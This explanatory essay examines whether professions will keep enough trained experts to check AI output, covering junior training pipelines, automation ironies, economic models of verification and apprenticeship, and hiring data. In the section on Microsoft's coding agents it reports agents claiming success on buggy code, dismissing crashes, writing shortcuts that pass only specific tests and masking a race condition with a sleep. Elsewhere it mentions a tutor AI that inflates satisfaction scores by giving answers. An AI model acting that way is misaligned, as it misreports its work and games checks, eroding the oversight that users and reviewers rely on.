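# The Supply of Human Experts Able to Check AI Work

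## How experts are formed and what checking AI work requires

The supply of human experts able to check AI work depends on how many people learn a profession well enough to judge it. Until now people have mostly learned professions by doing junior work, much of which artificial intelligence (AI) can now do. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight people about to become engineers and six engineers with at least six years' experience. One interviewee, a start-up founder in South Korea, said he let many of his junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and saw no effect on productivity. He doubted that a junior could do anything better than a 100,000-won subscription to Claude, an AI model. He said that engineers like him can tell whether the AI's output is right because they have long experience, but that the next generation "won't be in that position".

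Fourteen people from the researchers' own networks cannot show how common this is. One of the six engineers, at a large electronics company, said that juniors there still do much the same work as before, with AI added. But the founder's position is easy to imagine elsewhere. A law firm, for example, might have a partner review contracts drafted by an AI tool and not hire the trainee who would have drafted them ten years ago. This may cause no problems until the partner retires, when the firm may have no one trained to take over the reviews.

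Here, a junior is someone still learning under supervision, and a senior is someone others trust to judge work unsupervised. The expert pipeline is the sequence of education, junior work and supervised practice through which a profession turns juniors into seniors. Human oversight of AI, in which a person can monitor, correct or stop an AI system, depends on the seniors this pipeline produces.

### Producing and checking

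Checking a piece of work, or verification, means judging whether it is correct and fit for use, which is a different job from producing it. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) distinguishes execution, which produces a first-pass output, from evaluation, which covers diagnosing, auditing, reviewing and approving. Gan scored all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, the American database of occupations, for how much execution each contains. On a random sample of 200, the scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human coders, though the coders disagreed a good deal among themselves. The distinction is therefore usable, but many tasks involve both, as when a programmer checks a function while writing it.

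Some checks need hardly any expertise. A compiler automatically rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, and a test suite can confirm that a function returns the expected values. Neither can establish that the function was the right thing to build, or that the tests cover the case that will later fail. A diagnosis is even harder to check, because the evidence that would settle it may appear only when the patient gets worse. For a legal strategy, that evidence may never appear, because when a client loses, nobody learns whether another strategy would have worked.

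Most professional work mixes these. Legal Cheek's *Tighter deadlines, fewer billable hours and ‘supercharged’ imposter syndrome* (2026) reports a Reddit discussion in which a senior associate described a brief that AI had drafted from start to finish. A first-year lawyer checked whether the cited sources supported the text and found that they did not. The senior associate then reorganised and rewrote much of the brief. The anecdote is anonymous, but it illustrates that a patient beginner can compare a citation with its source, while seeing that an argument is in the wrong order takes someone who has constructed arguments before.

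Gan puts the difference between mechanical and human checks into a small formula. Let *m* be the share of checking that a machine can do at any scale, *G* the number of outputs that need a check, *κ* the human effort each one takes, and *V* the human capacity available. The share of outputs that gets checked is then

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*),

up to a ceiling of one. Suppose a machine can do a fifth of the checking, and people have the capacity for half of the human load. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If AI doubles the number of outputs and nobody hires more reviewers, it drops to 0.4. Where *m* equals one, volume makes no difference at all. A good deal of the disagreement about the future of human checking is disagreement about how close to one *m* can get in medicine or law.

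The formula counts checks but does not measure their quality. The relevant measure of quality is verification capacity, the ability of the available people to detect specified errors in AI work without relying on the AI's own account of it. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) insist on tying such a measure to a particular error and a particular task, because the number of assigned reviewers does not show whether any of them would notice the error.

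### What juniors learned, and how they paid for it

A firm can put much of what its senior staff know into manuals and checklists. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that such an art "can be passed on only by example from master to apprentice". Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, takes investment banking as an example. Filling in a financial model is largely a standard procedure, but choosing the right model and spotting an anomaly that the procedure would miss require tacit knowledge. Those two tasks are also most of what a reviewer of the finished model has to do.

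In the Korean interviews, one senior engineer put this more plainly, saying that a senior is someone who knows how work should *not* be done. A student said that AI had shown only good examples, which made bad ones hard to picture. There is firmer evidence that proximity matters. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues, who used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a large American firm to show that younger engineers who sat with experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

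Teaching of this kind takes up a senior's time, and juniors have usually done routine work in exchange instead of paying for it. Trainee lawyers read thousands of documents, did due diligence (the checking of a company's papers before a deal) and wrote first drafts. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios that this work always had two purposes, billing and training (*AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, 2026). Hospital residents work long hours for modest pay under doctors who correct them. Doctoral students run laboratory experiments while they learn which results to distrust. The founder who let his juniors go himself began as a part-time developer, writing code as told, debugging every day and testing whatever came back.

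Ide explains why beginners came to exchange labour for training. Outsiders cannot verify whether a master has passed on tacit knowledge, so a contract to teach it is hard to enforce. A beginner cannot borrow against the knowledge because a bank cannot repossess it, and wages cannot fall below zero. Automating entry-level tasks lowers the value of beginners' labour, so they have less to offer for training that may be worth as much to them as ever.

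How much this matters depends on how much the routine work taught, and some of it presumably taught very little. Ide's basic model assumes that every routine task gives a novice the same access to the expert's knowledge, but an extension drops that assumption. If AI took over only the tasks that taught nothing, juniors would have less drudgery without learning any less. Senior lawyers seem unsure that this will happen. Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work* (2026) describes interviews with sixteen leaders of large commercial firms, whose main worry was that firms would push juniors into higher-level tasks too early and leave critical skills underdeveloped. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has suggested that as AI improves, some lawyers may need to train without it. This idea can be tested, and experiments on learning with AI assistance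 bear on it directly.

None of this happens fast. The training lag is the time between entering a profession and being able to check its work unaided, and formal routes give a rough lower bound on it:

- In England, law firms run a six-year solicitor apprenticeship for school leavers, as Legal Cheek (2026) notes in its survey of trainee numbers. Graduates usually do two years of supervised work after their studies.
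- An American doctor spends four years in medical school and then three to seven in residency, depending on the specialty.
- Software has no general licence and hence no official figure. Yu and Moon set their own threshold for a senior engineer at six years in industry.
- A doctorate in the sciences commonly takes around five years, and many researchers add several more in temporary posts before they lead a group.

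These figures measure the time it takes to reach a licence, a title or a researcher's cut-off. The ability to check difficult work alone tends to come later, which is why a partner still reads what a newly qualified solicitor writes. A law firm that took on no school-leaver apprentices in 2026 would have fewer newly qualified solicitors in 2032 and fewer reviewers some time after that.

### Bainbridge's ironies

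The argument that automation can erode the skill of the people who supervise it is much older than generative AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made this argument about process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with examples from aircraft cockpits. The "ironies" are results directly opposite to what one would expect.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Removing the easy parts of the job can make the hard parts harder. Broadly, the operator must now watch the machine and take over when it fails.

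Taking over a process requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator adjusts a setting with few movements and the process settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades without use too, because people retrieve what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge thought that without such practice, people would mostly not understand or remember classroom teaching.

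Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A deeper difficulty is that the operator must check a system that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. If a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

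The first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators, who can do it because they once ran the process by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", and that nobody could expect later generations to have them. The founder in Korea said nearly the same about himself forty-three years later.

She proposed giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, having them practice on simulators, and designing computers to decide at a pace and by a method the operator can follow. Where a failure would happen too fast for a person to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene,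 may need the greatest investment in training people.

Bainbridge's argument about speed applies only in part to a lawyer checking a contract. A control-room operator may have seconds to act, while a reviewer can usually take a day over a document, and Bainbridge herself wrote that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her argument about skill carries over much better because it does not depend on speed. However, her remark about later generations expresses a worry, which she does not support with measurements of a second generation at work.

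### Lost practice, deference and missing training

When a human check fails, people tend to say that the reviewer "relied too much on the AI". That phrase covers at least three conditions, which need different remedies.

An expert may be out of practice. The best-known evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Gan and Gan discuss. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only nineteen doctors, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The study therefore suggests, but does not demonstrate, that doctors lose skill when they use AI assistance. If lack of practice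 is the problem, the remedy is more practice, because these experts have a skill to recover.

An expert who can find the error may still defer to the AI. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated suggestions and miss problems the system doesn't flag. Gan and Gan summarise research showing that it affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it, so more schooling is a poor remedy. A manager could tell this reviewer from one who has lost practice by giving both the same work with the AI switched off, since the reviewer who only defers should do well.

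The remaining case is the reviewer who never learned the skill. A refresher course has nothing to restore, and switching off the AI does not help. Such a reviewer will probably also defer to the AI, having little else to go on, so the problem can look like automation bias. It takes the longest to fix because it requires the full training period again, and seniors who are still around to teach. Tests of today's reviewers will not reveal it, because those reviewers trained before the change. In Gan's model, the number of senior evaluators falls only after the smaller cohorts reach seniority, a prediction Gan says is untested. The supply of experts is mainly a question about people who never learned, though lost practice and deference can make the shortage worse.

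People hold roughly four views on what will happen and what to do about it. The first is that a shortage is coming, because employers are cutting the junior work that trains senior experts and will notice the effect only when it is too late to train replacements quickly. The second is that supply will adjust, because firms that will need senior experts later have reason to keep hiring and training juniors now, and because scarce skills command higher pay. The third is that AI systems can do most of the checking, with people setting the standard and auditing part of the work, so far fewer experts will be needed. The fourth is that society should limit automation to work that people can still check, and should keep enough experts in practice to check it.

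## The case that too few people will be able to check AI work

People who expect a shortage point to two trends that make each other worse. AI produces more and more work that someone ought to check, and by taking over junior work it reduces the number of people who learn how to check it. The working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) puts both trends into one economic model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) The paper's main results follow from formulas that Catalini and colleagues chose, so the strength of the case depends on how plausible those formulas are.

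### Cheap to do, expensive to check

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own. In the model, the cost of having an agent do a task is the task's difficulty divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so doubling computing power halves the cost of every task. Difficulty is, broadly, the number of hard-to-measure things the right answer depends on. Knowledge includes public science and a firm's private records.

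The cost of checking a task is

reviewer's pay × feedback latency / reviewer's experience.

Feedback latency is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, which is milliseconds for code that fails to compile and years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues multiply by it because they count the whole time the reviewer is responsible for an undiscovered error, even if reading the work took only an afternoon. Experience lowers the cost because someone who has seen many start-ups can often guess how one will turn out. The formula does not include computing power, and the cost per check falls mainly as reviewers gain experience, which takes them time.

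The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do for less than a person's wage, minus the share that people can verify for less than the most anyone would pay for the check. The name reflects the view that AI can automate whatever people can measure, however difficult the work, and that verification is a measurement made after the work is done.

If agents can cheaply do six of ten equal-sized tasks and people can afford to check five, the gap is 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1. But if only three of those five are among the agents' six, the other three of the six are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. The unchecked share is then 0.3, three times the gap. The gap can even be negative when some tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use the gap as a rough gauge of pressure. The gap equals the unchecked share when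 agents can cheaply do every task that people can afford to check, which is the case in the limit where agents can do everything cheaply.

Firms may use agents on unchecked tasks anyway, because they save on wages immediately, while a failure may come years later and mostly harm someone else. Until then, the work can look fine. Examples from Catalini and colleagues include a hedge fund whose AI produces steady returns while building up a risk of rare but ruinous losses, and an AI tutor that raises satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. They expect spending on checks to fall to the minimum where the law makes firms pay little for such failures.

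The model comes close to assuming that the gap tends to widen. It lets computing power lower the cost of agents' work but not the cost of reviewing that work, so more computing power has to help agents more than reviewers. A sceptic would let computing power lower the cost of review too, by having AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues write down that variant, but they expect an AI checker to share the blind spots of the system it checks.

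### The missing junior loop

Agents outpacing reviewers would be a problem even if the number of good reviewers stayed the same. Catalini and colleagues argue that it will fall, through what they call the missing junior loop: people build experience by doing work, and firms are giving that work to agents. Their equation for the stock of experience has this form:

growth of *S* = δ × *E*ᵞ × (*W* + σ*P*)¹⁻ᵞ − *dS*

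- *S* is the stock of human experience, including the familiarity with unusual cases that lets a reviewer notice when something is off.
- *E* is the share of people's time that goes into formal education, and δ sets how quickly learning of all kinds turns into experience.
- *W* is the share of time that goes into measurable work, meaning work whose results people can capture in data. Routine junior tasks are the main example, though the category also covers some very difficult jobs.
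- *P* is the share of time in simulated practice. The fidelity σ runs from 0 to 1 and gives the value of an hour of such practice relative to an hour of real work.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of theory against practice. Catalini and colleagues suggest that it is high in theoretical physics and low in entrepreneurship.
- *d* is the depreciation rate, the fraction of the stock that is lost each year.

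The equation multiplies education by practice, so neither can fully replace the other. If *W* and *P* both reach zero, the product is zero however long people study, and the existing stock gradually disappears.

In an example with invented numbers, people spend 0.2 of their time in education, 0.45 on measurable work and the remaining 0.35 on steering and checking. γ is 0.5, δ is 1 and *d* is 0.1. The yearly gain is then the square root of 0.2 × 0.45, which is 0.3. The stock settles at 3, where the yearly loss of a tenth of the stock equals the gain.

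If agents take over most of the measurable work, so that *W* falls to 0.05, the yearly gain drops to 0.1 and the stock falls towards 1. At that level, with pay unchanged, each check costs three times as much under the formula for checking. The stock falls slowly, though, and would still be about 2.2 after five years and 1.7 after ten, so a firm that tested its reviewers early on might find little wrong.

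Suppose instead that people spend all the freed time, 0.4, on simulated practice. With a good simulator (σ = 0.8) the stock settles at about 2.7, and most of the loss disappears. With a poor one (σ = 0.25) it settles at about 1.7. The weight of theory matters as much as the quality of the simulator. The table gives the stock in the long run, as a percentage of its starting level, for the same fall in measurable work:

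| Weight of theory (γ) | No simulated practice | Poor simulation (σ = 0.25) | Good simulation (σ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 | 42 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 58 | 91 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 80 | 96 |

The same loss of junior work can therefore eliminate most of a profession's experience or barely reduce it, depending on two numbers that Catalini and colleagues assume rather than measure. They assert that γ is well below one for many high-stakes tasks. That is plausible for surgery or litigation, but the argument depends mostly on whether γ is closer to 0.2 or 0.8.

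They have high hopes for σ. AI could generate realistic cases on demand, including rare failures that trainees might otherwise wait years to see, and governments already subsidise simulator training in aviation, medicine and defence. In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini said that if the market no longer provides practice through junior work, society will have to create it on purpose. Yet the paper also warns that AI can automate any task that someone can simulate perfectly. If so, the best simulators may be in the fields that need human reviewers least. Imperfect simulators could still teach a great deal, as they already do for pilots.

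The formal proof avoids this difficulty by using a simpler equation, in which growth is *W* + *P* − *dS*. An hour of simulated practice then counts the same as an hour of work, so a profession could replace every lost hour of work with practice and end up where it started.

### What the equation takes for granted

The most important assumption is that trainees learn by doing measurable work. In the equation, every hour of it counts equally, whether a trainee spends it debugging or renaming files. Ide's extension, in which some routine tasks teach more than others, shows how much could depend on this. Catalini and colleagues cite Beane's research on robotic surgery, in which automation pushed residents into "shadow learning" to pick up essential skills. That is evidence that trainees can lose access to practice, but it does not measure how much an hour of document review used to teach.

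The equation omits steering and checking, so it implies that a junior who spent all day reviewing AI output would gain no experience. That seems too pessimistic, and to the extent that reviewing teaches people to review, the shortage would be smaller. The equation is too optimistic in another respect, because it has no term for seniors' time. Catalini and colleagues explain that juniors learn beside experts by seeing which details the experts ignore, but their equation implies that juniors would learn at the same rate with no experts left.

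Pay creates a further problem for the argument. In one extension, an expert's pay rises faster than their experience, so the most experienced reviewers are the most expensive per check. This helps explain why the hardest fields might go unchecked. But when the same formula is applied to the whole workforce, a loss of experience lowers the cost of checking, whereas the missing junior loop requires that cost to rise. The loop works if pay stays fixed or rises as reviewers become scarce.

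Gan and Gan criticise earlier accounts of lost skill for not specifying how much verification capacity an organisation needs when an automated check fails, how long that capacity lasts and how long it takes to rebuild. The argument that too few people will be able to check AI work has the same gap. Catalini and colleagues define a minimum stock of experience, below which people can no longer afford to check the tasks with the slowest feedback, but this definition does not establish how close any real profession is to that minimum. They also argue that senior workers speed up their own replacement because their corrections become training data for AI.

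### Whether firms are already cutting junior work

As evidence that the loop has begun to break, Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace work, while employment held steady or grew in those where they mainly use it to assist with work.

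*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites the same figure and a 25 percent fall in new graduates hired by big technology companies between 2023 and 2024. It adds that each check becomes more expensive as evaluators become scarcer, so people may stop checking work they check today.

The cause of the employment figures is disputed. Margondai and colleagues list published explanations other than AI: higher interest rates, a correction after companies overhired from 2021 onward, and changes to the tax code. Analyses that control for differences between firms find either no AI effect or only a recent one. Even a clear AI effect would show only that fewer juniors are working today. Whether the profession ends up with too few competent reviewers would still depend on everything in the equation.

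### Seniors sped up, juniors slowed down

Catalini expects the problem to appear first in software, which he told Farsight has the quickest feedback and the most automated tests. The best-known version of the case is also about software. It comes from Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president who works with software developers. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, published in the April 2026 issue of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, they argue that coding agents give senior engineers an "AI boost" and juniors an "AI drag". Seniors can direct an agent and judge what it returns, but juniors lack the judgement to do either, so they struggle to contribute and they take up seniors' time. A company that looks only at this year's output will hire seniors and automate the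 juniors' work.

Their example of the boost is Project Societas, Microsoft's internal name for its Office Agent. Seven part-time engineers produced a preview version in ten weeks, with more than 110,000 lines of code, 98 percent of it generated by AI. The engineers mostly specified goals and verified results. To read all the code, each would have had to read over 1,500 lines a week.

The mistakes they describe show why experience matters in checking AI work. One program kept crashing because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of parts of the program that run at the same time. The agent inserted a "sleep", an instruction to pause. That changes the timing, so the crash may stop appearing in tests while the fault stays in the code. A junior who saw the tests pass might well accept the fix. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, feedback from the tests takes seconds,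 but feedback on the fault itself could take months.

When the user challenged the agent's explanation, the agent replied that its reasoning had been wrong, but Russinovich and Hanselman note that agents also abandon correct reasoning when a user pushes back. So the user has to understand synchronisation (how parts of a program coordinate) well enough to judge whether the original reasoning was right. A skilled user can also make good use of sleeps. In another exchange, the engineer told the agent to insert them deliberately so that the race would occur reliably enough to debug.

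They also describe agents that reported success on code with serious bugs and dismissed crashes as irrelevant to the task. The agents chose inefficient algorithms, copied the same code into several places, left debugging code behind, and wrote shortcuts that passed particular tests but failed more generally.

Catalini and colleagues cite an empirical study by Brynjolfsson and others and an experiment by Noy and Zhang, both of which found that AI assistance helped less-skilled workers most. This seems to count against a shortage of people able to check AI work, but the two are compatible if AI mostly helps people produce work. A novice with AI may produce much better work than before and still be unable to tell which parts are wrong, which is arguably what Russinovich and Hanselman fear.

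### Preceptors

They propose that companies keep hiring juniors, accept that this reduces output at first, and make the juniors' growth an explicit goal. They borrow the term preceptor from clinical education, where it means an experienced practitioner who trains and assesses a newcomer on the job. Each preceptor would train three to five juniors on a real product team for at least a year. Juniors would take part in prompting, debugging and reviewing, and preceptors would explain aloud the reasoning they usually keep to themselves. Coding assistants would have a beginner mode that asks questions before writing code, and preceptors could read the chat logs to see where a junior went wrong.

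Russinovich and Hanselman say the traditional ratio is often around ten juniors to one technical lead, so a department with ten leads would once have had about a hundred juniors. Under their plan, it would have thirty to fifty at a time if every lead became a preceptor, and fewer if only a trained subset of seniors did the job, as they want. Those juniors would get much closer teaching. The plan could still produce as many seniors as before if most of the old hundred learned little and left.

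Catalini is less interested in preserving the old arrangement. In the same Farsight interview, he advised juniors to use every AI tool they can find and to learn by building things, and said they can now do many times what their seniors could at the same age. Russinovich wants some university classes to count using AI as cheating, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer*. Both men think expertise needs practice, but they disagree about whether AI gets in the way of it. Catalini told MIT Sloan that limiting AI to assisting people is unlikely to survive competitive pressure. He would rather change firms' incentives and build verification into how they use AI.

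The Microsoft article is thin evidence. InfoQ describes it as a peer-reviewed opinion piece, and its detailed cases come from one company, which also sells AI coding tools. Russinovich and Hanselman do not report a test comparing how well seniors and juniors find faults in the same agent output. They cite a drop of roughly 13 percent in young workers' employment, which is probably an earlier version of the 16 percent figure, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation. Their evidence that AI harms learning comes from adults writing school-style essays. The agent errors they describe date from before April 2026, and newer agents may make fewer of them, or make different ones that are harder to spot.

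Russinovich and Hanselman also have no results for their preceptors yet. InfoQ reports that Microsoft is piloting such programmes internally, and that Hanselman wants the company to measure senior engineers by their effect on people as well as on products. Many commenters on Reddit thought corporate incentives would defeat the idea. One anonymous commenter guessed that a junior takes about two years to become productive, while giving a mid-level developer an AI assistant brings a gain of perhaps 30 percent today. A manager with a yearly budget might well make the same calculation. Charity Majors, chief technology officer of the software company Honeycomb, wrote that wherever she had seen a company start hiring juniors in recent years, its senior engineers had lobbied for it and led the effort.

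## The case that the supply of experts will adjust

People who expect no lasting shortage usually argue that higher pay will draw in more experts. If many firms need someone to judge AI work and few people can, those few will earn more, and the higher pay will attract others to the career. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, quotes a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic who called pay packages of 100 million dollars over four years "pretty cheap" for the value they create. Hardly any reviewer will earn that much, but Autor and Thompson, whose research MIT summarises, found more broadly that automation raised wages in occupations where it removed the tasks that needed little expertise. If AI takes over document searches and first drafts in legal work, the judging that remains may well become better paid.

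Autor and Thompson also found that employment in those occupations fell. A profession with fewer experts can still have enough of them if each can check more. In Gan's formula for the share of outputs that gets checked, halving the human effort per check exactly offsets a doubling of the outputs. If a quarter of the reviewers also retired without successors, the effort per check would have to fall to three-eighths of its old level to keep the same share checked. Better tools might achieve some of this reduction. The senior engineers Yu and Moon interviewed said AI lets them handle tasks they would once have delegated, but this is evidence about producing work and does not show that they catch as many errors per hour. The extra production also takes time they could spend checking.

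Firms can also look ahead. A law firm that will need partners in ten years has a reason to train juniors now, even at a loss. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an article titled "IBM will hire your entry-level talent in the age of AI", which suggests that at least one large employer still wants beginners. However, a hiring announcement is weak evidence, and this one covers only one employer. Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, expect firms that adopt generative AI to reallocate their spending on training, which could affect early careers. A firm could therefore keep investing in skills but spend less on training beginners.

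Even if firms foresee a shortage of experts, each may prefer that another firm do the training. Skills such as reading a contract are useful to any employer, so a firm that pays to teach them may lose the trainee to a rival that paid nothing, a problem the economist Gary Becker identified long ago. Juniors' routine work used to cover this risk. Garicano writes that a law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at 400 to 600 dollars an hour and recover the cost of training before the associate left, but that it loses this income if AI does the review.

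### The bargain between senior and junior

Garicano and the economist Luis Rayo, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, worked out when such a bargain survives. Their model of AI builds on the one in their earlier paper, *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017). In the earlier model, a novice without money cannot make a binding promise to pay an expert later, and would leave without paying if the expert taught everything on the first day. So the expert teaches a first portion for free and releases the rest gradually in exchange for work, and the novice stays to learn the rest. The expert earns the most when the free portion lets the novice produce 1/e, or about 37 percent, of a graduate's output.

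A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a graduate produces *Y* a year, training lasts *T* years, and both sides discount the future at the rate *r*. A novice who leaves at once keeps their present output every year from now on. One who stays gets *Y* every year, but only after *T* years. The novice will stay only if their starting output is no more than *Y* × e⁻ʳᵀ. As training goes on and graduation gets closer, the expert can safely let the novice's output grow at the rate *r*, which exactly cancels the expert's own discounting. In today's money, the whole period of training is then worth this much to the expert:

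*T* × *Y* × e⁻ʳᵀ

Longer training gives the expert more years of labour, but the novice must start out knowing less. The product of those years and the novice's starting output is largest when *T* equals 1/*r*, at which point the starting output is *Y*/e.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to this arrangement, with two effects. First, AI does menial work very cheaply, so a novice who knows less than AI has no useful work to offer in exchange for training. The expert must therefore teach the novice for free until the novice is past AI's level. Second, AI may make a trained graduate more productive, which gives the novice more reason to work for training and lets the expert offer more in return. Rayo calls this a race, and Kim (2026), in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, describes the two effects as a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

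The expertise leverage ratio compares the two. It is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. When the ratio is above e, Garicano and Rayo prove that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI, and its length does not change. (Earlier statements of the rule, including the one Kim gives, divide by what AI produces on its own.)

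In an invented example, a fully trained lawyer at a law firm produces 300,000 dollars a year and a novice just good enough to outperform AI produces 60,000, a ratio of 5. With a discount rate of 20 percent, the firm would choose to start the novice at an output of 300,000/e, or about 110,000 dollars a year. That is well above the 60,000 needed to outperform AI, so AI does not affect the firm's choice. Training lasts five years and is worth about 552,000 dollars to the firm in present value.

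If AI improves until a novice must produce 150,000 dollars to outperform it, while the graduate's output stays the same, the ratio drops to 2. The firm has to give away more knowledge at the start than it would like, so less is left to sell. In the simplified model, training then lasts the natural logarithm of the ratio, divided by *r*, or about three and a half years, and the firm's gain falls to 520,000 dollars. The table adds a case in which AI almost catches up with the graduate and one in which it raises the graduate's output as well.

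| Graduate's yearly output | Output of a novice just ahead of AI | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $60,000 | 5 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $300,000 | $150,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $520,000 |
| $300,000 | $240,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $268,000 |
| $450,000 | $150,000 | 3 | 5 years | $828,000 |

At a ratio of 2 the firm loses only 6 percent of its gain, so dropping below e removes the guarantee without ending training. Training could stop at lower ratios, depending on costs that the table leaves out. If recruiting a junior and getting them started costs 300,000 dollars, the firm will still train at a ratio of 2 but not at 1.25. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, warns that the risk of collapse is greatest where onboarding is expensive. Collapse could also be sudden, because a fall in the gain from 552,000 to 520,000 dollars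 would give a manager little reason for alarm, and firms with similar costs would stop hiring at around the same time.

The last row gives the best argument for adjustment. AI is as capable as in the second row, but the firm gains more from training than it did before AI because the graduate is now 50 percent more productive. On this model, if AI mainly makes experts more productive, firms can be expected to keep training them without any help.

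### What the model leaves out

Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for a real profession. According to Kim, a company would have to track how much a highly trained person produces with AI and how much AI produces alone. This is especially hard for reviewers, because their output is largely the errors they keep from reaching clients or patients. Catalini and colleagues also argue that the failures of unchecked work mostly harm people outside the firm. If so, a firm will underestimate what a good reviewer is worth, and the ratio it uses for hiring could be below e even when the ratio for society is well above it.

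The assumptions about training time matter even more. In the 2013 version of *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, Garicano and Rayo assume that an expert could pass on all their knowledge at once, but takes years over it to extract more labour. Traditional training is then longer than learning requires, and a shorter apprenticeship under AI may produce an equally good senior. This is plausible where juniors spend much of their time on menial tasks such as renaming files. But Catalini and colleagues assume that experience comes from hours of work. If a lawyer needs five years of cases to sense that a clause is wrong, a firm that graduates people after three and a half years gets weaker reviewers. Both assumptions probably hold for some of what juniors do, and the balance between them depends on whether people can learn to check work they have never done.

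Garicano's essay describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill a person needs to supervise AI. People below it compete with AI, while people above it can use AI as a tool because they can, for example, recognise a subtle security hole in code it has written. He expects the threshold to keep rising. Each year, beginners would then have more to learn before they could be useful as reviewers, and somebody would have to pay for that training.

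Several parties could pay for training. Kim suggests that juniors could agree to work for lower pay for a long period afterwards, or that governments could offer grants or loans. The first idea depends on enforcing the sort of promise that the novice in the model cannot make. Singapore already has a scheme of the second kind, SkillsFuture, which Garicano writes refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs to firms that provide certified training in judgement. Rayo would prefer universities to teach broad principles well enough that graduates are worth more than AI alone on the day they start. In the model, this would spare the firm much of the first portion of training, which it provides for free. It would also move the cost to students and taxpayers, and it assumes that students can learn in a classroom what juniors used to pick up at work.

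### Junior hiring since 2022

The best data on whether firms are taking on fewer juniors come from ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and split them into fifths. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11 percent after November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three fifths it grew about 10 percent. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. By the same measure the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. (The figures of 13 and 16 percent that other authors cite come from earlier versions of this study, which used a different calculation.)

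Firms did this mainly by hiring less. Young workers in exposed jobs became no more likely to leave or lose them than other young workers. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, summarises a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum of Harvard that used résumés and job postings. It found that firms that adopted generative AI also cut junior employment mostly through slower hiring, and that they promoted more of their existing staff. The promotions could mean that juniors now become seniors faster, as the model of the shortened apprenticeship would predict, or that firms are filling senior posts from a pool of juniors they are refilling more slowly.

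Critics of the payroll study have offered other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points for the youngest workers between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap at 18 points, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. Interest rates therefore look like a poor explanation for this gap, although they may have reduced hiring in general.

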